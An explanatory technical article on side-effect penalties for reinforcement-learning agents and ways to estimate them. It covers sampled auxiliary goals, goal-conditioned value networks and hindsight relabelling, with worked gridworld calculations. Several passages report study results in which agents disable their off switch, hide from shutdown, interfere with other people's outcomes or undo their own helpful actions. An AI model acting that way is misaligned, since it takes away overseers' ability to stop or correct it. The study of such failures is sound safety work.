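# Estimating side-effect penalties over many possible goals with goal-conditioned value functions and successor features

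## What has to be estimated: a value for every possible goal

A side-effect penalty lowers an artificial agent's reward when its actions reduce what it, or anyone else, could still achieve. AI safety researchers proposed such penalties because a designer can state a task briefly but cannot list everything the agent should leave alone while doing it. Most of the proposed penalties are based on a set of goals that someone might later have. For each goal, the penalty depends on the difference between how well it could be pursued from the current state and how well it could be pursued if the agent had done nothing. Calculating this exactly requires a value for every goal in every state. A program can tabulate those values for a toy world, but it has to estimate them for anything much larger.

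### States, policies and values

These proposals come from reinforcement learning, which trains an agent with rewards. The field's standard model of the world is the Markov decision process. At each time step the world is in some state s, the agent takes an action a, and the world moves to a new state with probabilities that depend only on s and a. The agent then receives a number called the reward. A policy is a rule that gives an action for every state. A discount factor γ between 0 and 1 reduces the weight of later rewards. A reward k steps away is multiplied by γ^k, so with γ = 0.9, a reward of 1 two steps away is worth 0.81 now.

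The value of a state under a policy is the expected discounted sum of rewards for an agent that starts there and follows the policy. The Q-value of a state and an action is the same sum for an agent that takes that action first and then follows the policy. Optimal values and Q-values are those of the best policy. The optimal Q-values determine this policy, which takes the action with the highest Q-value in each state.

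A goal can be any reward function that someone might want maximized. The simplest kind pays 1 on arrival in one particular state g and nothing otherwise. If the shortest route from s to g takes N steps, the value of that goal from s is

V(s, g) = γ^N

or, where chance affects the route, the expectation of γ^N under the best policy for g. The value is 1 when the agent is already at g and 0 when no route exists. Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018), in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, call it the reachability of g from s and give a recursion for it: V(g, g) = 1, and for any other state V(s, g) is γ times the expected value of the next state under the best available action. As written, the recursion runs separately for each g.

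### From one vase to a general penalty

The standard example of a side effect comes from *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah and colleagues, 2016). A robot earns reward for moving a box across a room, and a vase of water stands in its path. The robot will probably knock the vase over, because its reward doesn't mention vases. A designer who thinks of the vase can add a negative reward for breaking it, but the robot could cause many other kinds of damage, such as shorting out a socket or gouging a wall. An objective that covers only one aspect of a large environment implicitly gives the rest no value, so even a tiny gain on the task can justify a large disruption.

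Penalizing distance from the initial state gives the agent a reason to resist changes from every other source, including natural processes and other people. An alternative is to penalize the agent only for making the initial state hard to return to. Krakovna and colleagues pointed out in 2018 that this penalty reaches its maximum with the first irreversible act, so it is the same for one broken vase as for a hundred. Once an agent has broken eggs to make an omelette, the penalty gives it no reason to avoid further damage.

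Their remedy was to look at many goals at once. The agent's reward at each step becomes the task reward minus β · d(s; s′). Here s is the state the agent has brought about and s′ is the baseline, usually the state that would have come about had it done nothing. The number β sets how heavily side effects count against the task; with a suitable value, the reward for the omelette outweighs the loss of the eggs, while a few saved steps do not outweigh the loss of a vase. The general form of the comparison is

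d(s; s′) = Σ over g of p(g) · f( V(s′, g) − V(s, g) )

For each goal, one subtracts the current value from the value at the baseline, applies a function f that determines which differences count, and multiplies the result by p(g), the goal's weight in the goal distribution. *Challenges for Using Impact Regularizers to Avoid Negative Side Effects* (Lindner, Matoba and Meulemans, 2021), a review, presents this as the structure shared by the field's main proposals.

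Relative reachability, which Krakovna and colleagues introduced, is the simplest case. Every state is a goal, all goals have equal weight, and f is the truncated difference max(x, 0), which counts losses and ignores gains.

### The vase room

For example, an agent starts in the left middle cell of a three-by-three room and can move up, down, left or right, or stay. A vase in the centre cell breaks when the agent enters that cell. If the agent's task is to reach the right middle cell, it can get there in two moves through the centre or four moves round the edge. The short route is worth 0.81 and the long one about 0.656, so an agent without a penalty breaks the vase.

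The agent can be in any of eight cells while the vase is intact, and in any of nine once it is broken. Each of these 17 states is a goal with weight 1/17. Nothing in the room moves by itself, so the baseline is the state with the agent in its starting cell and the vase intact. The table gives the number of steps to each goal from the baseline and from two states the agent might move to.

| Goal state | From the baseline | From the centre, vase broken | From the top middle, vase intact |
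|---|---|---|---|
| Intact, agent left middle | 0 | no route | 2 |
| Intact, top left | 1 | no route | 1 |
| Intact, bottom left | 1 | no route | 3 |
| Intact, top middle | 2 | no route | 0 |
| Intact, bottom middle | 2 | no route | 4 |
| Intact, top right | 3 | no route | 1 |
| Intact, bottom right | 3 | no route | 3 |
| Intact, right middle | 4 | no route | 2 |
| Broken, agent in centre | 1 | 0 | 1 |
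| Broken, each of 4 side cells | 2 | 1 | 2 |
| Broken, each of 4 corners | 3 | 2 | 3 |

Breaking the vase reduces the values of all eight intact-vase goals to zero. At the baseline, those values were 1, 0.9 twice, 0.81 twice, 0.729 twice and 0.6561, which add up to 6.5341. The nine broken-vase goals are each one step closer, but the truncated difference excludes gains. The penalty is therefore 6.5341 / 17, or about 0.384.

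Walking round to the top middle slightly lowers the value of three goals. The starting cell is now two steps away instead of zero (1 − 0.81 = 0.19), the bottom left is three instead of one (0.9 − 0.729 = 0.171), and the bottom middle is four instead of two (0.81 − 0.6561 = 0.1539). These losses sum to 0.5149, so the penalty is 0.5149 / 17, or about 0.030. The penalty for breaking the vase is nearly thirteen times as large.

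Even here, equal weights oddly penalize losing quick access to a broken vase. The top left corner is only one step from the start, but the penalty for standing there is about 0.062, twice that for the top middle. The corner is two steps from the centre, so all nine states with a broken vase are one step farther away than they were from the start. Krakovna and colleagues acknowledged in 2018 that people care about reaching some states much more than others, and suggested learning the weights from human feedback.

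### Other goals and other comparisons

*Conservative Agency* (Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli, 2019) lets the designer use any finite set of auxiliary reward functions as goals, not only single states. Its method, attainable utility preservation, penalizes an action a in state s by the sum of |Q(s, a) − Q(s, do nothing)| over that set. The sum is divided by the total of the do-nothing Q-values so that the penalty doesn't depend on the scale of the rewards. The method worked in small gridworlds even with randomly drawn reward functions. If each auxiliary reward depends only on the current state and transitions are deterministic, the difference between the two Q-values is γ times the difference between the values of the two next states. The penalty then matches the general formula, with the absolute value as f and the state after one idle step as the baseline.

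The absolute value penalizes gains as much as losses, even though it seems harmless for an agent to become better able to serve people's goals. Turner and colleagues defend this with the case of an agent that people are about to switch off. Once off, the agent can achieve nothing, so every value at the baseline is low. Hiding from whoever holds the switch raises all of them, and a penalty that ignores gains does nothing to discourage hiding. Krakovna and colleagues found support for this in one small gridworld in 2018. When the baseline was what would have happened had the agent done nothing since the start, agents penalized only for losses disabled the off switch, while those penalized for absolute changes left it alone.

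The absolute difference also penalizes the agent for improvements. In the vase room, it raises the penalty for the top middle from 0.030 to 0.061, because the three goals that came nearer now count as much as the three that moved farther away. It raises the penalty for breaking the vase only from 0.384 to 0.430. More seriously, Krakovna and colleagues note that an absolute penalty can get in the way of desirable change. Which f is better seems to depend on whether one worries more about a passive agent or an evasive one.

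Either way, f acts on each goal before the sum. Without f, gains on some goals would cancel losses on others. The three gains and three losses at the top middle would cancel exactly, so the walk would get no penalty. That is harmless for a walk, but the same cancellation could hide real damage. Krakovna and colleagues imagine an agent that destroys one thing and puts another in its place, leaving as many reachable states as before. A measure of total options shows no loss, but a goal-by-goal comparison does. An estimator therefore has to supply each goal's value, or at least each goal's difference, not just an accurate total.

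### Why there has to be a baseline

A simpler design would drop the comparison and reward the agent for keeping as many goals as possible within reach. Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2020) start from this idea in *Avoiding Side Effects By Considering Future Tasks*. They suppose that after the current task the agent will get a second, unknown task in the same environment, and they add a future-task reward proportional to Σ p(g) · V(s, g), where every state counts as a goal and all goals have equal weight.

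The bare bonus causes problems when something other than the agent changes the world. In the test case, a conveyor belt in a sushi restaurant carries a dish towards a diner who will eat it. Once the diner has eaten the sushi, the agent can never again reach a state that contains it. An agent with the bare bonus therefore takes the sushi off the belt to keep its own options open, and in the experiments it did so every time the bonus was exact.

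They call this interference. The bonus gives an incentive to interfere if, with the task reward set to zero, some policy earns more than the default policy (doing nothing, for example). Their smallest example has two states, and the world moves irreversibly from x0 to x1 unless the agent prevents it. The agent gains by preventing the move whenever p(x0) > (1 − γ) · p(x1). With γ = 0.9, the goal distribution must weight x1 at least ten times as heavily as x0 for the agent to have no incentive to prevent the move.

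The cure is to count a goal only as far as it would have been achievable anyway. Krakovna and colleagues replace V(s, g) by a value that, in a world without chance, equals the smaller of V(s, g) and V(s′, g), where s′ is the state the default policy would have reached by now. Since

V(s′, g) − min( V(s, g), V(s′, g) ) = max( V(s′, g) − V(s, g), 0 )

the bonus is a quantity the agent cannot influence minus the relative-reachability penalty, and the two give the same incentives. In the vase room the bonus, before scaling, falls from 0.799 at the start to 0.415 when the vase breaks, and the drop is the same 0.384 as before. For deterministic worlds they prove that nothing beats the default policy on this bonus alone. With chance in play the matter is less settled. If a visitor knocks over a vase one time in ten, one wants the agent to be judged against what this visitor would have done, and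 outside a simulator there is no obvious way to find that out.

Which baseline to use is a separate dispute. Comparing with the starting state reintroduces interference. In the 2018 experiments, agents with this baseline took the sushi under both relative reachability and attainable utility. Comparing with a world in which the agent never acted avoids this but can lead to offsetting. For example, an agent rewarded for rescuing a vase from a conveyor belt may collect the reward and then put the vase back. Comparing with the result of one idle step from the previous state removes offsetting, including the useful kind. If an agent opens the front door to go shopping and lets in wind that will topple a vase, it is penalized when it opens the door and then has no reason to close it. Lindner and colleagues also point out that idling is not always safe, for example when the agent is driving a car.

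With any of these choices, the agent has more to estimate, because it needs the value of every goal at s′, which it may never have visited, as well as at s. Methods that catch delayed damage need still more values, because they roll both states forward under inaction and compare the values along the way.

### The size of the table

The vase room has 17 states and 17 goals, so the full table of V(s, g) has 289 entries, or 1,445 with a Q-value for each of the five actions. When every state is a goal, the table grows with the square of the number of states, and each object that can move or break multiplies the number of states. A room of 100 cells with five breakable vases has roughly 100 × 2^5 = 3,200 states, which gives about ten million entries. Adding one box that can stand on any cell gives about 320,000 states and a hundred billion entries.

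Krakovna and colleagues stated in 2018 that the exact form of relative reachability is intractable for anything more complex than a gridworld. In 2020 their exact method ran out of memory on a gridworld puzzle with three boxes and three coins. If goals may be arbitrary reward functions, as attainable utility preservation allows, the table needs infinitely many columns.

Averaging the goals into a single reward function replaces thousands of problems with one, and this is exact for any one fixed policy. *Supervised Reward Inference* (2025) gives the standard argument that, because expected return is linear in the reward, a policy's average return over many reward functions equals its return under their average. An agent that must commit to one policy without ever learning which reward is the true one should therefore maximize expected return under the average reward.

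A side-effect penalty depends on how well the agent could do on each goal with a policy chosen for that goal. In the vase room, averaging the goals before choosing a policy gives a very different result from averaging the best value for each goal. To combine the goals, suppose each gives a reward of 1 for every step the agent spends in its state. Since the agent can stay put, each goal's value is then 0.9^N / (1 − 0.9), ten times its earlier value. The average of the 17 reward functions is 1/17 in every state, so the agent collects 10/17, about 0.588, whatever it does and whether or not the vase is whole. A penalty based on that number would be zero everywhere. The average of the 17 best values is 7.99 at the start and 4.61 after the vase breaks.

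In general, the best value of the average goal is at most the average of the best values, because a single policy does at most as well on each goal as the best policy for that goal. *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022) proves this as the result that the value of reward information is non-negative. The gap between the two quantities is the value of knowing the goal before acting. *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power* (Turner, Smith and colleagues, 2019), which measures power as a rescaled average of best values, gives an example in which each state's reward is drawn at random between 0 and 1. An agent stuck in one state expects 1/2 per step, while an agent that can settle in the better of two states expects 2/3. Under the average reward function, every state's reward is 1/2, so both agents get 1/2 per step.

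One objective can include both kinds of average. *Formalizing the Problem of Side Effect Regularization* (2022) considers an agent that will learn its true reward function at some unknown time. Until then, the best it can do is earn the average reward. Afterwards, its return depends on how well it can optimize the reward it has learned. The best behaviour trades the two off according to p, the probability of learning the true reward at each step. The average-reward part can be solved as a single problem, but the other part still requires one solution per goal.

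Instead of computing these values, *Be Considerate* (Alizadeh Alamdari, Klassen and colleagues, 2021) assumes that the agent already has a probability distribution over value functions, which may belong to other people or machines. It adds the average value under that distribution to the agent's reward. The paper lists as a limitation that it does not address how to acquire, represent or compute with a realistic distribution.

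## The simplest estimate: sample a few goals and learn each separately

The simplest way to handle a table of that size is to learn only a small part of it. A designer draws N goals at random from the goal distribution, trains one Q-function for each, and averages the N comparisons between acting and doing nothing. This is a Monte Carlo estimate, which uses a random sample to approximate the full sum. Attainable utility preservation works this way. An estimator that shares work across goals is only worth building if it covers more goals with the same amount of training, or the same goals with less training.

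### One update, step by step

In 2019 Turner and colleagues gave the agent this reward for taking action a in state s:

R_AUP(s, a) = R(s, a) − λ · PENALTY(s, a) / SCALE(s)

R is the task reward. PENALTY is the earlier sum of absolute differences in Q-value, and SCALE, which divides it, is the sum of the do-nothing Q-values. The fraction is the change in what the agent could achieve, as a share of what it could achieve by waiting. λ sets the weight of the penalty, and Turner and colleagues interpret λ loosely as the designer's estimate of how badly R might be misspecified.

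In the vase room, suppose the designer draws three of the 17 goals. The agent stands in the left middle cell, and γ is 0.9 as before.

| Sampled goal | Q of doing nothing | Q of moving right, into the vase | Q of moving up |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intact, agent bottom middle | 0.729 | 0 | 0.656 |
| Intact, agent bottom left | 0.810 | 0 | 0.729 |
| Broken, agent right middle | 0.729 | 0.810 | 0.656 |

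When the agent moves right, the learner observes one transition, from the starting state to the centre with a broken vase. For each goal, it computes a target equal to the goal's immediate reward plus γ times the best Q-value stored for the next state. The target is 0 + 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81 for the third goal and 0 for the two intact-vase goals. The learner then moves the stored entry a fraction α of the way to the target. In these experiments α was 1, so the target replaced the old entry. Finally, it computes R_AUP from the auxiliary tables and updates the agent's own Q-function in the same way.

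Here PENALTY is 1.62 and SCALE is 2.268, so the fraction is 0.71 for breaking the vase. It is 0.10 for moving up. With λ = 0.67, the default in the 2019 experiments, the return after subtracting the discounted penalties over the whole trip is about 0.26 for the short route and 0.42 for the walk round the top, so the agent leaves the vase alone.

The reward keeps changing while the auxiliary tables improve, but Turner and colleagues prove that Q-learning still converges. One transition can update all N tables because the environment's dynamics do not depend on the reward. With tables, memory and computation therefore grow in proportion to N, but the amount of experience the agent needs does not have to. That advantage disappears if each goal needs its own network, trained on its own policy's behaviour.

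If reaching the task's goal ends the episode, the agent can't achieve any other goals afterwards, so PENALTY equals SCALE. Their ratio is then 1, and the agent's reward for finishing is 1 − λ. When λ is above 1, this reward is negative and the agent never finishes.

### The error from sampling

The three goals in the example were a fairly lucky draw. Nine of the 17 goals have a broken vase, so the probability that three independent draws all have one is (9/17)^3, or about 0.15. In that case, the fraction for breaking the vase would be 0.11, about the same as for an ordinary step, and the agent would take the short route. With five draws, the probability falls to 0.04.

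Estimating the size of the penalty accurately takes more sampled goals than settling the choice of route. Under the truncated difference, the exact penalty for breaking the vase is 0.384, and the standard deviation of the loss across the 17 goals is 0.414. The standard error of an average over N draws is 0.414/√N, so halving it takes four times as many draws. It is 0.13 for ten draws and 0.076 for thirty.

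The penalty is much harder to estimate when a side effect harms only a few goals. Suppose it reduces value by the same amount for a fraction p of the goals and leaves the rest unaffected. The probability that a sample of N goals includes none of the harmed ones is (1 − p)^N, and the standard error as a share of the true penalty is √((1 − p)/(pN)). The table shows both for p = 5%. The last column assumes a million training steps per goal, as in the SafeLife experiments described below.

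| Goals sampled | Chance of missing the harm | Standard error, relative to the penalty | Training steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.95 | 436% | 1 million |
| 5 | 0.77 | 195% | 5 million |
| 10 | 0.60 | 138% | 10 million |
| 30 | 0.21 | 80% | 30 million |
| 100 | 0.006 | 44% | 100 million |
| 1,000 | practically 0 | 14% | 1 billion |

If harm affects one goal in twenty, it takes 59 randomly sampled goals to bring the chance of missing it below 5%. If it affects one goal in a thousand, it takes about 3,000.

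These figures assume that the side effect is fixed before the goals are drawn. In practice, the designer draws the goals once and the agent then trains against them for a long time. If there are many ways to do the task, the agent will tend to settle on one that does little harm to the sampled goals, and it receives no penalty for harming goals outside the sample.

### How many goals the gridworlds needed

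The first experiments went better than one would expect from this arithmetic. Turner and colleagues used five gridworlds with episodes of at most 20 steps. In Options, the quickest path to the goal pushes a crate irreversibly into a corner, and in Damage, it bumps into a pacing human. The other three tested whether the agent would disable its off switch, undo its own rescue of a vase, or block a pallet on its way to someone. By default, there were thirty auxiliary reward functions, each of which gave every state a number drawn uniformly between 0 and 1. The agent explored at random for 4,000 episodes, then mostly followed its current best policy for another 2,000.

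The version that learned entirely by trial and error got the best possible outcome in four of the five worlds. Turner and colleagues varied the number of auxiliary rewards and found that five were enough. With a low discount factor γ, the values depended on the agent's immediate surroundings, so every step drew a large penalty. With γ very close to 1, the auxiliary values took too long to learn. The best γ in the Options world was about 0.996.

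The one failure was the off switch, and sampling more goals would not have helped. The agent is shut down unless it disables the switch within two steps. If it waits one step, it can still disable the switch on the next, and the best policy for almost any auxiliary goal does so. The Q-values of disabling the switch and of waiting are therefore nearly equal. For a goal that gives a reward of 1 for every step the agent stays on, the penalty for disabling the switch is 1, whereas a comparison with actual shutdown would give 250. A planning agent that compared the values several steps later, after inaction in both branches, did not disable the switch.

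Turner and colleagues also tested relative reachability, which covers every state as a goal, on the same worlds. It passed Options and Damage too, but failed two of the others because of its baseline and its truncated difference. Covering all the goals gave no advantage in these tests. However, the worlds have only dozens of states, so using thirty random rewards barely reduced the number of goals to learn. The evidence that sampling works comes mostly from the runs with five random rewards.

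*Formalizing the Problem of Side Effect Regularization* reports a harder test in Options and Damage, with 20 random auxiliary rewards. After ten steps, the agent received a new reward function. Its score was the reward it had already earned under that function plus the most it could still earn. The test used 1,000 new functions, drawn from the same uniform distribution as the auxiliary ones. In Options, the penalized agent beat an unpenalized one on 78% of them, with a median gain of 10.3. In Damage, it won on only 49%, with a median difference of −0.03. The paper doesn't explain the gap.

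The results were very different under a reward function that rewards the goal and subtracts 2 for the side effect. The penalized agent was ahead by 472 in Options and 495 in Damage, close to 500, the discounted total of a penalty of 2 on every future step at γ = 0.996. So in Damage, 20 random goals were enough to make the agent avoid the human, although doing so did not help with about half of all random goals.

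The experimenters also removed the absolute value, so that gains and losses could cancel, and got the same policies. This result is hard to interpret because the signed formula, as printed, rewards the agent for lowering its average value and penalizes it for raising it, so one would expect it to encourage irreversible damage. At the least, these two gridworlds seem too simple to show which form of the penalty is better.

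Tong, Lu and colleagues (2025) use the same recipe in *Autonomous Alignment with Human Value on Altruism through Considerate Self-imagination*. They keep a separate Q-function for each of 30 random reward functions, which they describe as imagined environments. Their agent has to reach a target on a seven-by-five grid and can smash vats that stand in or near its path. The penalty averages only the losses. Unlike in ordinary Q-learning, a new target value replaces the stored value only if it is higher. This can reach the correct value in a deterministic environment, but if outcomes are random, it would keep the value from the luckiest one.

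In the simplest room, the penalty raised the share of vats left whole from 0.038 to 0.995. In a C-shaped room the share rose only from 0.499 to 0.666, so the agent still smashed a third of them. When a person was trapped in the vat on the direct path, the penalty cut the share of episodes in which the agent freed the person from 98.7% to 0.3%. Without the penalty, the agent had freed the person only because the vat was in the way. Tong and colleagues then evaluated the same 30 functions from the trapped person's position and added the result to the reward, which raised the rescue rate to 99.8% without any further training of the functions.

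### One goal in SafeLife

*Avoiding Side Effects in Complex Environments* (Turner, Ratzlaff and Tadepalli, 2020) applied the method in a much larger setting, the SafeLife test suite, whose levels have billions of states. SafeLife is based on Conway's Game of Life, in which each cell of a grid lives or dies according to how many of its neighbours are alive, so a small disturbance can spread. The agent moves around, creates and destroys cells, and earns reward for tasks such as growing grey cells in marked areas. The levels also contain green patterns, which the reward ignores. The side-effect score measures how much the green cells at the end differ from how they would have been if the agent had never acted. A perfect score is 0, and each disturbed pattern adds roughly 4.

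The agent first took 100,000 random steps, and the experimenters used the observations to train an autoencoder, a network that compresses each observation and then tries to reconstruct it. The compressed form was a single number, which served as the only auxiliary reward. Assigning a random number to every state would have made the auxiliary values far too hard to learn. The agent then spent a million steps learning a Q-network for the auxiliary reward and 3.9 million learning the task under the penalty, with λ rising gradually. This version of the penalty has no SCALE term. The baseline was proximal policy optimization (PPO), a standard learning algorithm, trained on the task reward alone.

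| Task | Side effects, relative to PPO | Reward, relative to PPO |
|---|---|---|
| Grow grey cells, few green patterns | 28% | higher |
| Remove red cells | about 75% | similar |
| Grow grey cells, more green patterns | 63% | lower |
| Grow grey cells, with random spawners of new cells | 39% | 111% |

This is a strong result for one goal, but it has limits. Turner and colleagues tested the agents on the levels used for training, in sets of eight, and the results varied a good deal between sets. In a separate series of runs on the first task, agents with the same settings still caused just over half as many side effects as PPO. The team also suspects that the penalty helped the agent learn the task, which would explain why it outperformed PPO on some tasks. The choice of goal mattered too. When the team replaced the autoencoder with a random weighting of the pixels, the penalty reduced side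 effects by 48% on the task with spawners and only slightly on the others.

Each run used slightly more compute than PPO, about 8 GPU-hours compared with 6, but this covered only one goal. Learning thirty goals at a million steps each would take 30 million steps before the agent began its task, compared with five million for the whole run now.

More goals also made things worse. The experimenters tried one, two, four and eight auxiliary rewards on the first task, and four or eight did worse than one, the reverse of the pattern in the gridworlds. This surprised them, and they did not explain it. One possible reason is that these runs kept the one-number code and made each auxiliary reward a function of it, so on the paper's description the extra rewards were copies of the first, at most rescaled. They would then add no new goals, only more networks with their own learning errors. If so, the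 result is not evidence against sampling a more varied set. Longer codes, which do allow varied rewards, also tended to raise the side-effect score, apparently because the rewards built from them were harder to learn.

### Why so few were enough, and when they should not be

Turner and colleagues suggest that the best achievable values of different goals are strongly correlated. Most goals share bottlenecks. An agent that has shut itself in a corner or been switched off does worse at nearly every goal, so the loss will appear in its value for almost any one of them.

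They also prove a bound that explains why harmless actions rarely get large penalties, even with a poor sample of goals. If the agent can get from one state to another within k steps and back within k steps, then the values of the two states differ by at most (1 − γ^k)/(1 − γ) under any reward function with values between 0 and 1. At γ = 0.996 and k = 2, this limit is about 2, while the largest possible difference is 250. A penalty based on a single goal may miss real damage, but it can't be large for a step that the agent can easily undo.

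Counting states gives a rough idea of how often damage affects a random goal. The room with 100 cells and five vases has about 3,200 states. Given a random reward function, a patient agent that can reach any state and stay there heads for the one with the highest reward. Breaking one vase makes half of the states unreachable, so the best state is lost with probability 1/2. The chance that five such goals are all unaffected is 1 in 32. The size of the vase makes no difference, because any object that can break irreversibly splits the states in this way. This fits the finding that five rewards were enough in the gridworlds, although the crate there doesn't divide the states so neatly.

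The same reasoning shows a weakness in large worlds. The best of 3,200 uniform random numbers is on average 0.9997, and the best of the remaining 1,600 is 0.9994. The agent loses about 0.0003 per step, because a nearly perfect state is still available. In the vase room the loss, from the best of 17 to the best of nine, is 0.044. In a large world, uniform random rewards produce a penalty for most irreversible damage, but it is so small that errors in the learned values can easily be larger.

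People's goals are also much narrower than a reward function that assigns a random number to every state. If a house contains twenty objects and each goal concerns one of them, breaking one object affects 5% of the goals, as in the table above. Throwing out a box of old letters interferes with almost no one's goals except the rare wish to read them, and a few sampled goals will probably all concern something else. Autoencoder rewards have a similar problem, since harm that barely changes the image barely changes the reward. Turner and colleagues add that damage far from the agent may not affect its auxiliary values at all.

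One remedy is to choose the goals deliberately. Turner and colleagues proposed in 2019 that an agent could first learn to handle vases, to clean and to make widgets, and then use the resulting Q-functions in a more ambitious job. This helps with harm the designer can anticipate. Catching other harm requires a large sample of goals, and how much training that takes depends on how much the learners can share. If values are correlated across goals, a single network should be able to learn many of them together. Turner and colleagues suggest in the SafeLife paper that this correlation may be why networks that take the goal as an input had already worked.

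## Training one network that takes the goal as an input

With separate learners, the hundredth goal takes as much training as the first. A goal-conditioned value function shares training across goals by taking the goal as part of the network's input, so one set of weights produces V(s, g) for every state and goal. What the network learns about reaching one corner of a room also changes its estimates for the other corners. Schaul, Horgan and colleagues (2015) proposed training such a network in *Universal Value Function Approximators* and called it a UVFA.

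The goal given to the network can be a state, a set of states, or a vector of numbers that specifies a reward function. In the simplest case, g is a state in the same format as s. Krakovna and colleagues argued in 2020 that goal states should be enough for a side-effect penalty, because more complex tasks often break down into simple ones. For example, an agent that leaves two vases whole can still do a later task that needs both.

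### Two ways to feed in the goal

The most direct design concatenates the state and goal descriptions and feeds them to one network, which outputs a single number. This design assumes nothing about how states and goals interact, but the whole network has to run again for every state-goal pair.

The two-stream design has a network φ that turns the state into a vector of length d and a network ψ that turns the goal into another vector of the same length. A simple function combines them into a value. The usual choice is the dot product, which multiplies the vectors entry by entry and adds up the results:

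V(s, g) ≈ φ(s) · ψ(g)

Computing each value as the dot product of a state vector and a goal vector suits a side-effect penalty well. To compare the current state with the baseline over 1,000 goals, the agent computes two state vectors, 1,000 goal vectors and 2,000 short dot products. It can reuse the goal vectors until the network's weights change.

The design also shrinks the table. For the room with 100 cells and five vases, storing one vector of length five for each state and another for each goal takes 32,000 numbers, instead of about ten million values. Networks don't have to store the vectors at all, since they compute them from the descriptions of the states and goals.

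Schaul and colleagues also found a faster way to train the two streams when some values are already known, for example from a small set of separate learners. They arrange the known values in a table, with a row for each state and a column for each goal, and find a vector for each row and column so that the dot products match the table as closely as possible. Then they train φ and ψ to output those vectors. In a gridworld with two seven-by-seven rooms, this took about a tenth as many training steps as fitting the values directly.

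### What the dot product assumes

Dot products of vectors of length d can exactly reproduce a grid only if its columns are all weighted sums of the same d columns, which means the grid has rank d or less. The design therefore assumes that a few patterns account for the values of all the goals.

Strictly speaking, the vase room violates this assumption. Its 17 columns are linearly independent, so an exact dot product needs vectors of length 17, and the factorization saves nothing. A rough version needs only two numbers:

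| | First entry | Second entry |
|---|---|---|
| State with the vase intact | 1 | 1 |
| State with the vase broken | 0 | 1 |
| Goal with the vase intact | 0.817 | 0 |
| Goal with the vase broken | 0 | 0.8 |

Here 0.817 is the average value of the eight intact-vase goals from any state with the vase intact. Breaking the vase reduces all eight estimates from 0.817 to 0, so the penalty is 8 × 0.817 / 17, or 0.384, the same as the exact figure. These vectors ignore the agent's position, so walking round the edge gets no penalty instead of 0.030, and the agent still has an incentive to take that longer route.

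Real environments seem to allow similar compression. In a gridworld with four rooms, Schaul and colleagues factorized the true values and found that vectors of length three already captured much of the structure. One entry seemed to separate the insides of rooms from the corners, and the other two together identified the room. Policy quality, which is 1 for the best policy and 0 for random movement, reached its maximum at a short vector length, while the error in the values kept falling as the vectors got longer.

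An agent can act well despite large errors in its value estimates if those errors affect all actions equally, because it only needs the best action to have the highest estimate. A penalty subtracts one estimate from another and compares the result with the task reward, so errors in the estimates directly affect the penalty. Vectors with enough dimensions for reaching goals may therefore have too few for measuring losses in value.

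Independent objects make the problem harder. Five vases can be whole or broken in 32 combinations, and the agent can reach one combination from another only if it doesn't have to mend anything. A table of values with a row for each starting combination and a column for each goal, both ordered from least to most damage, is triangular, with zeros for every impossible repair and positive values on the diagonal. Such a table always has full rank, so a plain dot product needs state and goal vectors of length 32 to get all the zeros right, and each extra vase doubles that length.

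Passing the dot product through a sigmoid, an S-shaped function that maps any number to between 0 and 1, largely removes this difficulty. The state vector can contain a constant and five entries that record which vases are broken. The goal vector can contain a constant and a large negative number for each vase that must be whole. The dot product then falls sharply for each of those vases that the agent has broken, and the sigmoid turns the result into a value near 0. Each vector needs six numbers instead of 32, although this method still ignores where the agent is.

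Schaul and colleagues point out that in a reversible environment, where getting from s to g takes as long as getting back, a designer can use the same network for the state and goal streams, which guarantees symmetric estimates. This shortcut would ruin a side-effect penalty, because a symmetric network cannot represent irreversible damage. In the vase room, the value of reaching "broken, agent in centre" from the start is 0.9, and the value of reaching the starting state from there is 0, but a symmetric network has to give both the same number.

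### One transition, many goals

When no known values are available, the network has to learn from experience. For each observed transition, the learner picks some goals and computes a target for each, as separate learners do. The target is γ if the next state is the goal, and otherwise γ times the best estimate for the next state. The learner then adjusts the weights to move the estimates towards the targets. Any transition can be used to train the estimates for any goal, whatever the agent was trying to do at the time.

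When the agent walks into the vase, that one transition provides targets for all 17 goals. If the estimates at the centre are already right, the targets are 0 for the eight intact-vase goals, 0.9 for the state the agent has just entered, 0.81 for the four goals one step further on, and 0.729 for the four corners. Updating the network towards these targets also changes its estimates for neighbouring states and goals that were not part of the update, which would not happen with a table.

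That sharing can also make learning unstable. Each target depends on the network's own estimates, so an error at one goal can spread to others and come back in later targets. Schaul and colleagues found that training this way was prone to instability, and that much smaller learning steps sometimes helped but slowed learning. They also tried replacing the dot product with γ raised to the power of the distance between the two vectors, which keeps every estimate between 0 and 1. With this change, a network trained on about a quarter of all state–goal pairs in a gridworld with two ten-by-ten rooms generalized well to the rest, though its policies were not optimal.

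### Relabelling failures as successes

Most transitions provide little information about most goals. If the agent never reaches g, every training target for g is γ times an earlier estimate, and none comes from an actual success. *Hindsight Experience Replay* (Andrychowicz, Wolski and colleagues, 2017) illustrates this with a row of n bits. Each action flips one bit, and the agent has to match a goal pattern within n steps. With 40 bits there are about a trillion patterns, so an exploring agent will practically never match the goal by chance.

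Their solution is hindsight relabelling, which treats the states that the agent actually reached as if they had been its goals:

1. The agent picks a goal, acts for one episode, and stores every transition together with that goal.
2. The learner chooses some states that the agent reached during the episode.
3. It stores the same transitions again with those states as goals, and recalculates the rewards.
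4. It trains the network on a mixture of the original and relabelled transitions.

In the vase room, suppose the agent tries to reach the right middle cell with the vase intact. It moves up, then right, then down into the vase. The episode fails for the original goal, but it contains a complete three-step route to the goal "broken, agent in centre", with values of 0.729, 0.81 and 0.9 along the way. With repeated updates, the agent will later learn that moving straight into the vase is faster.

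A standard Q-network solved the bit-flipping task only up to 13 bits, while the same network with relabelling easily solved it up to 50 bits. Andrychowicz and colleagues also tested a simulated robot arm that had to push a box, slide a puck, or pick up a box and place it at a target. The learning algorithm failed on all three tasks without relabelling and solved them almost perfectly with it.

Hindsight goals worked best when four or eight of them were drawn from later in the same episode. Drawing them from all the states seen during training worked worst, and was the only option that did not reliably solve pushing and placing. In *Hindsight Goal Ranking on Replay Buffer for Sparse Reward Environment*, Luu and Yoo (2021) favoured the later states on which the network's estimates were most wrong. Their method needed 2.9 times fewer samples than plain relabelling on four simulated robot tasks.

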